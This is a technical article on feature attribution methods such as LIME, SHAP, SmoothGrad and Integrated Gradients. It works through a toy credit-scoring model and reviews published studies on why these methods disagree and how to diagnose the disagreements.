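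The kernel width can also change a coefficient's sign. In the same example, narrowing the kernel puts more weight on copies with good payment records. The loan's coefficient becomes positive at a width just under 1 and reaches about 0.10 at a width of 0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg found similar sign changes in a model trained on wine data.

They recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. They give the default width as √(0.75·d) for d features. At that width, a copy in which every feature has changed bins still has about half the original's weight. A kernel this wide makes the coefficients more stable, but the coefficients then describe the model's behaviour across most of the training data, which isn't what most people would understand by a local explanation.

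For linear models, LIME's coefficients depend on the bins but not on the width. A feature's coefficient is its slope times the difference between its average value in the original's bin and its average value in the other bins (the first minus the second). In the toy credit score, each £1,000 of income adds 5 points. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from zero to £100,000. With four bins, someone earning £51,000 gets an income coefficient of +83 and someone earning £49,000 gets −83, because two bins meet at £50,000. With five bins, both people are in the middle bin, where the average income is £50,000. The average across the other four bins is also £50,000, so both coefficients are zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this cancellation in a linear model with ten features, where moving from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

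Garreau and von Luxburg's first study of LIME, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), used weights based on the actual distance between the values. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients of about zero. But it gave x1 and x2 coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users shouldn't rely much on the sizes of the coefficients.

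They write that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel narrows, and their experiments show the same. The cause is probably the software's ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and dominates when the copies have hardly any weight. The weighted fit alone doesn't do this, since their formula for linear models doesn't depend on the kernel's width. If all the coefficients are tiny, the reason may therefore be that the kernel is too narrow, not that the features don't matter.

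Narrow kernels also need more copies, because few copies land close enough to the input to get much weight. With too few copies, the coefficients vary from run to run. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sufficient number of copies that grows in proportion to e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that number by about 160,000. This is an upper bound, so fewer copies may be enough in practice.

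Sampling more copies of the input can't make a linear formula fit a curved model. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) tested formulas with five coefficients and found that beyond a certain number of samples, the remaining error came only from the formula's limited form. Sampling closer to the input generally reduced the error, except for a model trained on the COMPAS criminal justice data, which had little local structure. LIME's error was 1.2 to 1.6 times that of two newer methods at every setting.

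For photographs, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that if the model is smooth, LIME's coefficient for a patch resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients of its pixels. But the two methods can differ even in sign. In the running model, the on/off fit with equal weights gives the loan +0.1, and Integrated Gradients gives it −0.067.

### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

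The simplest measure of the response near the input is the gradient, which lists the model's slope in each feature at the input. For the running model, the gradient is (x2² − 0.4, 2·x1·x2), which equals (0.6, 2) at (1, 1).

Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. It equals the gradient here because both values are 1, but changing a feature's unit changes only the gradient. If the lender measures the loan on a scale from 0 to 100, the loan's slope falls from 0.6 to 0.006, while the product stays at 0.6. The gradient alone can't rank features with different units unless a one-unit change in one feature is comparable to a one-unit change in another.

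Gradient × Input has the opposite weakness because it depends on where zero is. Suppose the lender stores each feature as its value minus 1, so the scale runs from −1 to 0. The applicant's values are now (0, 0) and both products are zero, although the gradient is still (0.6, 2). *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed this with two networks for handwritten digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks had the same outputs and gradients for the same pictures, but Gradient × Input gave different results. Integrated Gradients also gave different results when the reference was zero for both networks, but not when it was a black image.

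The products are the shares relative to zero if the model is linear, but otherwise their sum needn't be useful. Here it is 2.6. Smilkov and colleagues note that the multiplication makes pictures look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = the average of the gradient at x + ε, where each feature's noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

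Averaging helps when a model has small ripples. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over noise with σ = 0.1 cancels the swings and gives 1.

The running model has no ripples, so a little noise hardly matters. The loan's slope becomes the average of (1 + ε)² − 0.4, which is 0.6 + σ². The payment record's slope is the average of 2·(1 + ε1)·(1 + ε2), which is 2 because the two noises are independent. The result is therefore (0.6 + σ², 2):

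| σ | Loan | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.85 | 2 |

The ranking reverses once σ² exceeds 1.4 (σ above about 1.18). That is far too much noise for features that run from 0 to 1, since many of the copies would have a negative loan or twice as many bills paid as there were bills. But even slight noise produces impossible applicants, because the input (1, 1) is at the top of both scales and about three quarters of the copies have at least one feature above its maximum.

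*AdaptGrad* (2024) raises this problem for photographs, where the added noise pushes pixels outside the valid range of brightness. It attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's pictures to these out-of-range copies, and found some of this remaining noise in almost every picture, at levels of up to 12.6%. It proposes adapting the added noise to the range of the features.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, but say the best level depends on the image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. They had no correct answer to compare against, so they judged the results by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the pictures for two classes differed. By that standard, SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on 200 randomly chosen images.

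Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckled pixels in a raw gradient may be the ones the network relies on, in which case smoothing would remove correct information. For ordinary photographs, they show the absolute values of the slopes because brightening a ball can raise or lower its class score depending on the background. Taking absolute values makes the pictures clearer but hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

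### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

LIME uses only the model's outputs and SmoothGrad uses only its slopes, but under certain conditions they have the same expected result. Suppose we make copies by adding normal noise to the input and fit a linear formula to the outputs by ordinary least squares. Because the noises are independent, the expected coefficient for feature i is

the average of f(x + ε)·ε_i, divided by σ²

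By Stein's lemma, the average of f(x + ε)·ε_i for normal noise ε equals σ² times the average slope for feature i. This follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density p(ε) is −(ε/σ²)·p(ε). Dividing by σ² gives the average slope, which SmoothGrad computes.

This holds in the running model. For the loan, the average of (1 + ε1)·[(1 + ε2)² − 0.4]·ε1 is σ²·(0.6 + σ²). For the payment record, the corresponding average is 2σ². Dividing both by σ² gives (0.6 + σ², 2) again.

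In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved the result for any number of features, including when the noise is correlated. They call the regression C-LIME, for "continuous LIME". Unlike ordinary LIME, it has no bins or on/off features and no limit on the number of features. It also doesn't weight copies by closeness, because the noise already keeps most of them close to the input.

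The result therefore doesn't make ordinary LIME equivalent to SmoothGrad, as the running model's attributions of (0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 2) show. The result also requires a model without jumps. A decision tree, for example, might return 0 below x = 0 and 1 above it. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0, as it would for any decision tree. C-LIME at x = 0 gives about 0.4/σ because the jump tilts the fitted line, so C-LIME is the more informative of the two methods for decision trees.

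Agarwal and colleagues also bounded how much the expected explanation can change between nearby inputs. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance t changes the expected explanation by at most G·t/(2σ). Increasing the noise level σ therefore guarantees more stability, but it also means averaging over less similar inputs. In their bounds, the number of copies needed for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number needed for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features. SmoothGrad also stabilized with fewer copies in their experiments. It is the better choice when gradients are available, but C-LIME can be used when only the model's outputs are.

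### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this connection to eight methods. Each one finds the linear formula that best matches the model over some neighbourhood. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in whether the formula has to match the model's outputs or its slopes. With a reference of zero, the running model gives:

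| Method | Altered inputs | What the formula matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes | (0.6, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | normal noise | slopes | (0.6 + σ², 2) |
| C-LIME | normal noise | outputs | (0.6 + σ², 2) |
| Gradient × Input | the input scaled by a number just below 1 | slopes | (0.6, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | the input scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes | (−0.067, 0.667) |
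| LIME, with halving | features switched off, closer copies count more | outputs | (0.27, 0.67) |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off, Shapley weights | outputs | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | drops in output | (0.6, 1.0) |

For the two methods that scale the input, each slope is with respect to the scaling of a feature, so the result includes the feature's value. DeepLIFT doesn't fit the scheme because its results depend on a network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

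The scheme is looser than the table suggests. Han and colleagues require the model and the formula to take the same kind of input, and they say LIME doesn't meet this requirement when it uses on/off features to explain a model with continuous ones. Occlusion fits only because its formula matches drops in output instead of the outputs themselves. Still, the table is a good guide to why the methods disagree. Their formulas have to match different quantities at different inputs, and no single linear formula can do all of that for a curved model.

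Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error any linear formula can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and use the line from the original input to that point as the second neighbourhood.

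In the running model, the interaction sets a minimum for this error. A linear formula has no interaction, so its errors at the four on/off combinations, added with alternating signs, must equal the model's interaction of 1.0. At least one error must therefore be 0.25 or more in size. The equally weighted LIME fit has an error of size 0.25 at all four combinations, so no linear formula has a smaller maximum error across them.

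The theorem is less informative than its name suggests, since the second neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about. The practical differences can be large, though:

| Change from (1, 1) | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 falls by 0.01 | −0.0199 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| x2 falls to 0 | −1.0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Both fall to 0 | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 |

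The gradient accurately estimates the effect of the small change, and KernelSHAP does so for the return to the reference. Neither gives the correct effect of removing the payment record alone, which Occlusion measures exactly.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by testing whether the explanation of a linear model returns the model's weights. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues confirmed this on a linear model of life expectancy with 20 features. For continuous features, they therefore recommend methods that add noise, or Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input without the final multiplication. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. For features with several separate values, such as a number of children, they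 consider none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one that alters the input in a way that suits such features.

One of their arguments against on/off methods for continuous features is convincing. If a model contains sin(πx) and the input is x = 1, the term is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so switching the feature can't detect it. But testing whether a method returns a linear model's weights favours slopes from the start, even though slopes and shares can both describe such a model correctly, as the earlier investment model showed. The running model's features are continuous, so the advice would lead to (0.6, 2), which can't explain why this applicant scored 0.6 more than somebody at (0, 0).

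The more useful advice is to first choose a neighbourhood that contains the changes that matter to the user. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat LIME's neighbourhood as a modelling assumption that researchers should state. Evaluation results also depend on which changes are tested. When Han and colleagues set supposedly unimportant features to zero in a neural network, the on/off methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input identified such features best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

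### Training does not fix the slopes

All methods that use slopes have a further problem, which a better choice of neighbourhood may not solve. Training adjusts a model until its outputs are close to the right answers, but it usually doesn't constrain the slopes directly. Srinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can agree at infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. For example, the functions x and x + 0.01·sin(1000x) agree wherever the sine is zero and differ by at most 0.01 elsewhere, so training data with ordinary measurement error couldn't distinguish them. Their slopes at x = 0 are 1 and 11, respectively.

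In classifiers, the gradients of the logits can vary even more without affecting predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 100·x1 to both logits of a two-class "cat" and "dog" classifier raises both slopes for x1 by 100 without changing any prediction. The gradient of one logit may therefore reveal little about how the classifier decides. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, avoids this problem because the added function cancels.

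The slope of 11 is arbitrary, but it correctly describes how this particular model would respond to a tiny change. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as a pattern that the model learned from the data. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about 1 for both functions, so it handles fine ripples well. It can't help much if the model behaves arbitrarily across a whole region without training data, and adding noise to a photograph may move it into such a region.

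*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a wider range of methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradients. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some models that the prediction alone does not. Common explanations are not informative without assumptions about the model, but they become so if the user already knows that the model is simple or that its output changes only gradually.

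Srinivas recommends training models to be smooth. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) studied image classifiers trained this way, for example by penalizing large gradients or adding noise to the images. The gradients of these classifiers look more like the objects in the photographs. Srinivas and Bordt attribute this to the classifiers being less sensitive to changes that produce unrealistic images than to changes that produce realistic ones. They also found that too much robustness reduces accuracy. Retraining also produces a different model, so it can't help a lender explain a decision the old model already made.

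## How much the methods disagree in practice

The interaction in the running model is larger than the model's total change in output, so this example could exaggerate how much methods disagree. But common methods also rank features differently for models trained on real data, sometimes in nearly opposite orders. In published experiments, average rank correlations between methods range from about 0 to 0.9, depending on the methods, the features and the kind of data.

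### What data scientists count as a disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. Krishna and colleagues recruited the interviewees through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so data scientists in general probably compare methods less often.

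Most interviewees (21) relied mainly on which features ranked highest, typically looking at the top five to ten. Many also cared about the features' signs (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). Hardly anyone counted a difference in scores as a disagreement since, as 24 of them pointed out, a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value aren't directly comparable.

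One interviewee described two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. Judging a model this way is risky because changing the attribution method can be enough to reverse a feature's sign, as switching from Shapley values to Integrated Gradients does for the loan in the running example.

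### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare only the top k features, meaning those with the largest scores regardless of sign. The other two compare the order of any set of features the user chooses, which can be all of them. Suppose two methods explain the same loan application as follows:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
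| Existing loan | +30 | −0.9 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −0.5 |
| Income | +15 | +0.6 |
| Age of account | +6 | +0.2 |
| Years at address | +2 | +0.1 |

With k = 3, the measures give very different results. The last column shows the average for two methods that choose the features' order and signs at random.

| Measure | What it counts | A and B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top-k features that both lists contain | 100% | 60% |
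| Rank agreement | those that also have the same position | 33% | 20% |
| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign | 67% | 30% |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same position and sign | 0% | 10% |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 90% | 50% |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which for n features without ties is

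1 − 6·(the sum of d²)/(n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Missed payments and income swap second and third place, so each has a d² of 1, and the other three features have a d² of 0. The correlation is 1 − 6·2/(5·24) = 0.9.

A and B therefore agree completely by one measure and not at all by another. A reported percentage means little without the measure, the value of k and the number of features.

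### Results for tables, text and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, where the models predict whether a commercial risk score rates the defendant as high risk
- German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants
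- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles, which a neural network sorts by topic
- ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories a pretrained network assigns to photographs

For methods that use sampling, the researchers either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Sampling error therefore shouldn't account for much of the disagreement.

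For COMPAS, they compared the top five of the seven features. Feature agreement was relatively high, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because two random lists of five out of seven features share 71% of their features on average and always share at least 60%. Rank correlations varied widely. The reviewed version of the paper reports negative correlations on multiple defendants for 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, while an earlier version reported 10 pairs. A negative correlation means that features near the top of one list tend to be near the bottom of the other.

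For every measure, value of k and model with gradients, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients. Any two methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, whereas Integrated Gradients gives shares and Gradient × Input approximates them.

Logistic regression, one of the models in the experiment, shows why these groups are so stable. Its output is S(z), where S is the logistic curve and z is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The four methods give feature i these scores, with a reference of zeros for Integrated Gradients:

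- plain gradient: w_i · the slope of S at the input
- SmoothGrad: w_i · the average slope of S over the noisy copies
- Gradient × Input: w_i · x_i · the slope of S at the input
- Integrated Gradients: w_i · x_i · the average slope of S along the line from the reference

The slope of S, averaged or not, is the same for every feature, so it can't affect their order. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad therefore always rank the features identically, as do Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The second pair's ranking differs from the first's only because those methods multiply by x_i, as in the earlier investment example, even though the log odds contain no interactions. Sarpong and Commey think most reported disagreements are of this kind, between methods that compute different quantities, and that it would be strange if such methods agreed.

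Disagreement tended to be stronger for German Credit than for COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more disagreement, but their follow-up gives this only limited support. Going from 7 features to 128 did not drastically change disagreement overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

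For news text, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but random lists of this length would score only about 0.02. The measure is also very strict for long lists, because moving one word from first place to eleventh changes every word's position. Rank correlations were higher, at about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. The lists were therefore loosely similar, even though words seldom had the same position in both. Agreement on COMPAS was also higher when they used a version of rank agreement that gave partial credit for nearby positions.

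The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, and their rank correlation was 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the size of the features may matter a great deal. This is plausible, since the other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly on pixels, including pairs that agree on tabular data. But their comparison changes the methods as well as the feature size. The segments also came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, which often divide a photograph into only a few regions, and methods can agree more easily when they have fewer regions to rank.

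### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues recruited another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and judged whether the explanations in each pair agreed. In 68% of the answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients saw some disagreement, which fits the groups above.

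Krishna and colleagues selected the examples behind the 68% figure, so it doesn't estimate how often methods disagree. They also describe the selection in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they say they wanted to show various levels of agreement, but in an appendix they say they chose the defendant for whom each pair of explanations correlated most. If the appendix is right, explanations would agree less in typical cases.

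When participants saw a disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option. In 38% of all cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons were mostly about a method's reputation:

- KernelSHAP: 36% of the reasons were that SHAP suits tabular data, and 25% that it was more familiar.
- LIME: 54% were that LIME suits tabular data.
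- Integrated Gradients: 86% were that its paper was better.

University participants' most common reason for preferring an explanation was that it matched their intuition (40% of their reasons). This is a poor test, because one purpose of an attribution is to reveal when a model relies on something unexpected, like the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier. One participant gave a better answer, saying the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline (a share) or the model's immediate local behaviour (a slope).

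Only 14 people described how they resolve disagreements in their own work. Seven made arbitrary choices, such as using a favourite algorithm or the one with the best-documented software. Another five didn't know or didn't resolve them, and two used a measure of how well an explanation matches the model. The study's headline figure, that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or are unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

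### One network and five replacements

Disagreement can be just as serious within a single method. In July 2026, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a neural network that finds floodwater in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell across the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water. They kept the network and the scoring rule the same and tried five replacements:

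| Replacement for the patch | What looked important |
|---|---|
| Lowest pixel value | land more than water, in all types of scene |
| Average value of land | water in some scenes; in others, water counted against the prediction |
| Random value based on the surrounding pixels | much the same as the average value of land |
| Patch from another image | much the same as the average value of land |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | shorelines and narrow rivers |

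Calm water reflects little radar back to the satellite, so the lowest pixel value looks like water. Filling land with that value creates a false pond, which confuses the network and makes the land look important, so the score partly measures the effect of the pond. Shuffling keeps the pixel values but breaks up edges, so it tests whether the network needs a clean boundary.

Three of the replacements gave similar maps, but these results aren't independent. Most of the dataset is land, so random values and random patches usually resemble land. Schlegel and Hänsch found that the averaged maps from these two replacements came close to the map made with the average value of land.

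The scores also depended on patch size. The patches were squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels a side, as well as irregular segments that followed the image's contours. Larger patches received larger scores because they removed more of the image. They also often covered both a river and its banks, so it was impossible to tell from the score which of the two had mattered.

To check the maps, Schlegel and Hänsch removed parts of each image in order of importance. With the map based on the lowest pixel value, the network still found most of the water after losing the top 60% of regions in the wettest scenes and 85% to 95% in some drier ones, so that map had missed regions the network relied on. The maps based on the average value of land did much better in two of the five types of scene, where the network's performance collapsed within the first 10% to 30% of removals, but they also did poorly in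 the other three. This check somewhat favours the average value of land, because it also replaced water with that value.

### Language models

Two recent comparisons involve language models, although neither compares rankings of the words in a prompt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used text labelled by sentiment. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Across 116 of these features, the pairwise rank correlations between Integrated Gradients, another gradient-based method and SHAP ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and the two gradient-based methods agreed most. The weights of a small classifier trained on the same features had almost no correlation with any of the three (0.04 at most), so ranking features by those weights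 was not a substitute for attribution here.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the words in a question that influence a model's answer also influence its explanation. Two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and explained each answer five times. The researchers measured each word's influence with LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients, then ranked the five explanations by how well their word scores matched those for the answer.

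Over 10,880 questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would give the same averages, so these figures show no agreement beyond chance, although Admoni and colleagues call it moderate agreement. The methods may still agree about the most important words, because small differences in word scores could reorder five similar explanations.

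How consistent a model appeared also depended on the method. For the larger Llama model, the average rank correlation between the scores for the answer and those for the explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. With cosine similarity, which gives large scores more influence, LIME gave the higher value, 0.08 compared with 0.02. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to be more consistent according to one method, but the gains mostly did not appear when measured with the other. Someone who trained a model this way and checked it only with the same method could easily overestimate the improvement.

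### Medical images

*AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported that the tools used to explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most". The study it covers, *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, June 2026), has less dramatic results.

Da Silva trained three neural networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Da Silva then explained their predictions with two versions of LIME, a fast approximation of SHAP, and two related methods, GradCAM and GradCAM++. The GradCAM methods use slopes to weight the patterns detected in a network's late layers, which gives a coarse map of the image. Da Silva converted each map into a marked region and compared the regions using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the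 sum of the two areas. The coefficient ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

| Pair of methods | Average Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| GradCAM++ and LIME (average of three segmentations) | 0.71 |
| GradCAM++ and SHAP | 0.68 |
| GradCAM and LIME (square grid) | 0.52 |

GradCAM++ and LIME had the highest overlap of any pair, and GradCAM and grid-based LIME had the lowest. If two regions are the same size, a coefficient of 0.71 means they share 71% of their area, so these methods highlight fairly similar regions. The study found no single best method. GradCAM++ matched the pathologists' annotations best, while SHAP did best when da Silva tested the maps by removing the top-ranked pixels. The article's claim that the explanations themselves conflict seems to come from this split between the two tests.

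The lowest overlap figure may be little better than chance if the marked regions were large, because two random regions that each cover half an image would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.5. Da Silva also used the absolute values of the SHAP scores, so the comparison could count SHAP as agreeing with another method even if SHAP scored some tissue as evidence against cancer and the other method scored it as evidence for cancer.

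### The same method applied to different models

People sometimes also use "disagreement" to mean that one method gives different explanations for two models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compared SHAP explanations of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only inputs that all five models put in the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5.

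Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs of explanations differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. The first figure can overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different even if they only swap their third and fourth features. But some differences were substantial. For COMPAS defendants whom both a tree-based model and logistic regression rated as high risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in logistic regression.

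A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Correlations below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Both explanations in such a pair can be right, because they describe different models. One model may rely mainly on prior convictions and the other on age. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, their exact Shapley values would be identical under the same removal rule. But the models in this study only had to predict the same class for the inputs being explained, so one could have assigned a defendant a 55% probability of being high risk and another 95%.

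Thackshanaramana attributes the differences mainly to the type of model, because trees can represent interactions and linear models can't. With SHAP, the average correlation was 0.26 higher for pairs of tree-based models than for pairs of a tree-based and a linear model. With LIME, tested on five datasets, it was only 0.08 higher. Thackshanaramana thinks LIME's linear formulas hide real differences between the models. The type of model probably explains part of the gap with SHAP, but the study also used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which may have exaggerated the differences.

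In another experiment, pairs of tree-based models trained on the same data with different random seeds had perfectly matching explanations. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that randomness in training doesn't cause the gap. But the software, XGBoost, uses no random sampling by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The neural networks are a better test of randomness, and more than a third of their comparisons fell below 0.5.

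Explanations of language models can also change between versions of a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the words and word fragments in sentences by attention, a measure of how much a model draws on each of them. Rankings from ten versions of a model, each made by adding random noise to the weights, had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Among 59 pairs of neighbouring words or fragments, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. The figure was 14.5% for fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less than the noise did.

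## Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose one analyst explains the running model, x1·x2² − 0.4·x1, with shares of (0.1, 0.5), and another gets (−0.115, 0.57). The existing loan helps the applicant in one list and hurts in the other. To find out why, it helps to ask these questions in order:

1. Do both lists explain the same output, using the same features?
2. Has each calculation converged, so that more computation would hardly change it?
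3. Are both lists slopes, or both shares?
4. Do both methods use the same reference and removal rule?
5. If so, how does each method divide the interactions?

Sarpong and Commey propose a shorter protocol. They check the output and the size of the features, then compare removal rules and references, then measure each method's error against a run with a larger budget. They call the disagreement substantive only if all of this matches. In the list above, the error check comes sooner, because each analyst can do it alone and there is little point in discussing numbers that a longer run would change. The list also includes a separate question about slopes and shares, which the shorter protocol leaves implicit, and goes on to cover where a substantive disagreement comes from.

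In the example, the first analyst used Shapley values and the second used Integrated Gradients with too few steps. The exact result for Integrated Gradients is (−0.067, 0.667). The gap in the loan's share is 0.215, of which 0.048 is numerical error and 0.167 comes from dividing the interaction differently. For the payment record, the numerical error reduces the apparent gap from 0.167 to 0.07.

Sarpong and Commey also state that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their removal rule, reference, path and perturbations. This is a good warning, but two exact methods that shared all these choices would give identical numbers, so the most informative comparison is between methods that differ in exactly one choice.

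### Numerical error

With Integrated Gradients, numerical error comes from averaging the slopes at a limited number of points. The second analyst divided the line from the reference to the input into ten equal steps and took the slope at the start of each, at t = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. At these points t² averages 0.285 instead of 1/3, so the shares are 0.285 − 0.4 = −0.115 and 2·0.285 = 0.57. They add up to 0.455, which falls short of the required 0.6 by a completeness gap of 0.145.

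| Points used | Loan | Payment record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of each of 10 steps | −0.115 | 0.57 | 0.455 |
| End of each of 10 steps | −0.015 | 0.77 | 0.755 |
| Middle of each of 10 steps | −0.0675 | 0.665 | 0.5975 |
| Start of each of 100 steps | −0.072 | 0.657 | 0.585 |
| Exact | −0.067 | 0.667 | 0.6 |

Both slopes rise along the line, so averaging them at the start of each step gives too low a value, and averaging them at the end gives too high a value. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula uses the end points. With five steps, it gives the loan an attribution of +0.04, so numerical error alone can change an attribution's sign.

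*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates the error from using the starting point of each step. It multiplies the rate at which the slope is changing at each step by the square of the step's length, adds up the results, and halves the total. For the loan this gives 0.045, close to the actual error of 0.048. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error.

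Sundararajan and colleagues normally use 20 to 300 steps, which bring the result within 5%, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is not close enough. For a translation model they needed 100 to 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model against 128 references, used 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for the other five. Even a 5% error can be too large when a feature's share is small. In the running model, 5% of the total is 0.03, nearly half the loan's share.

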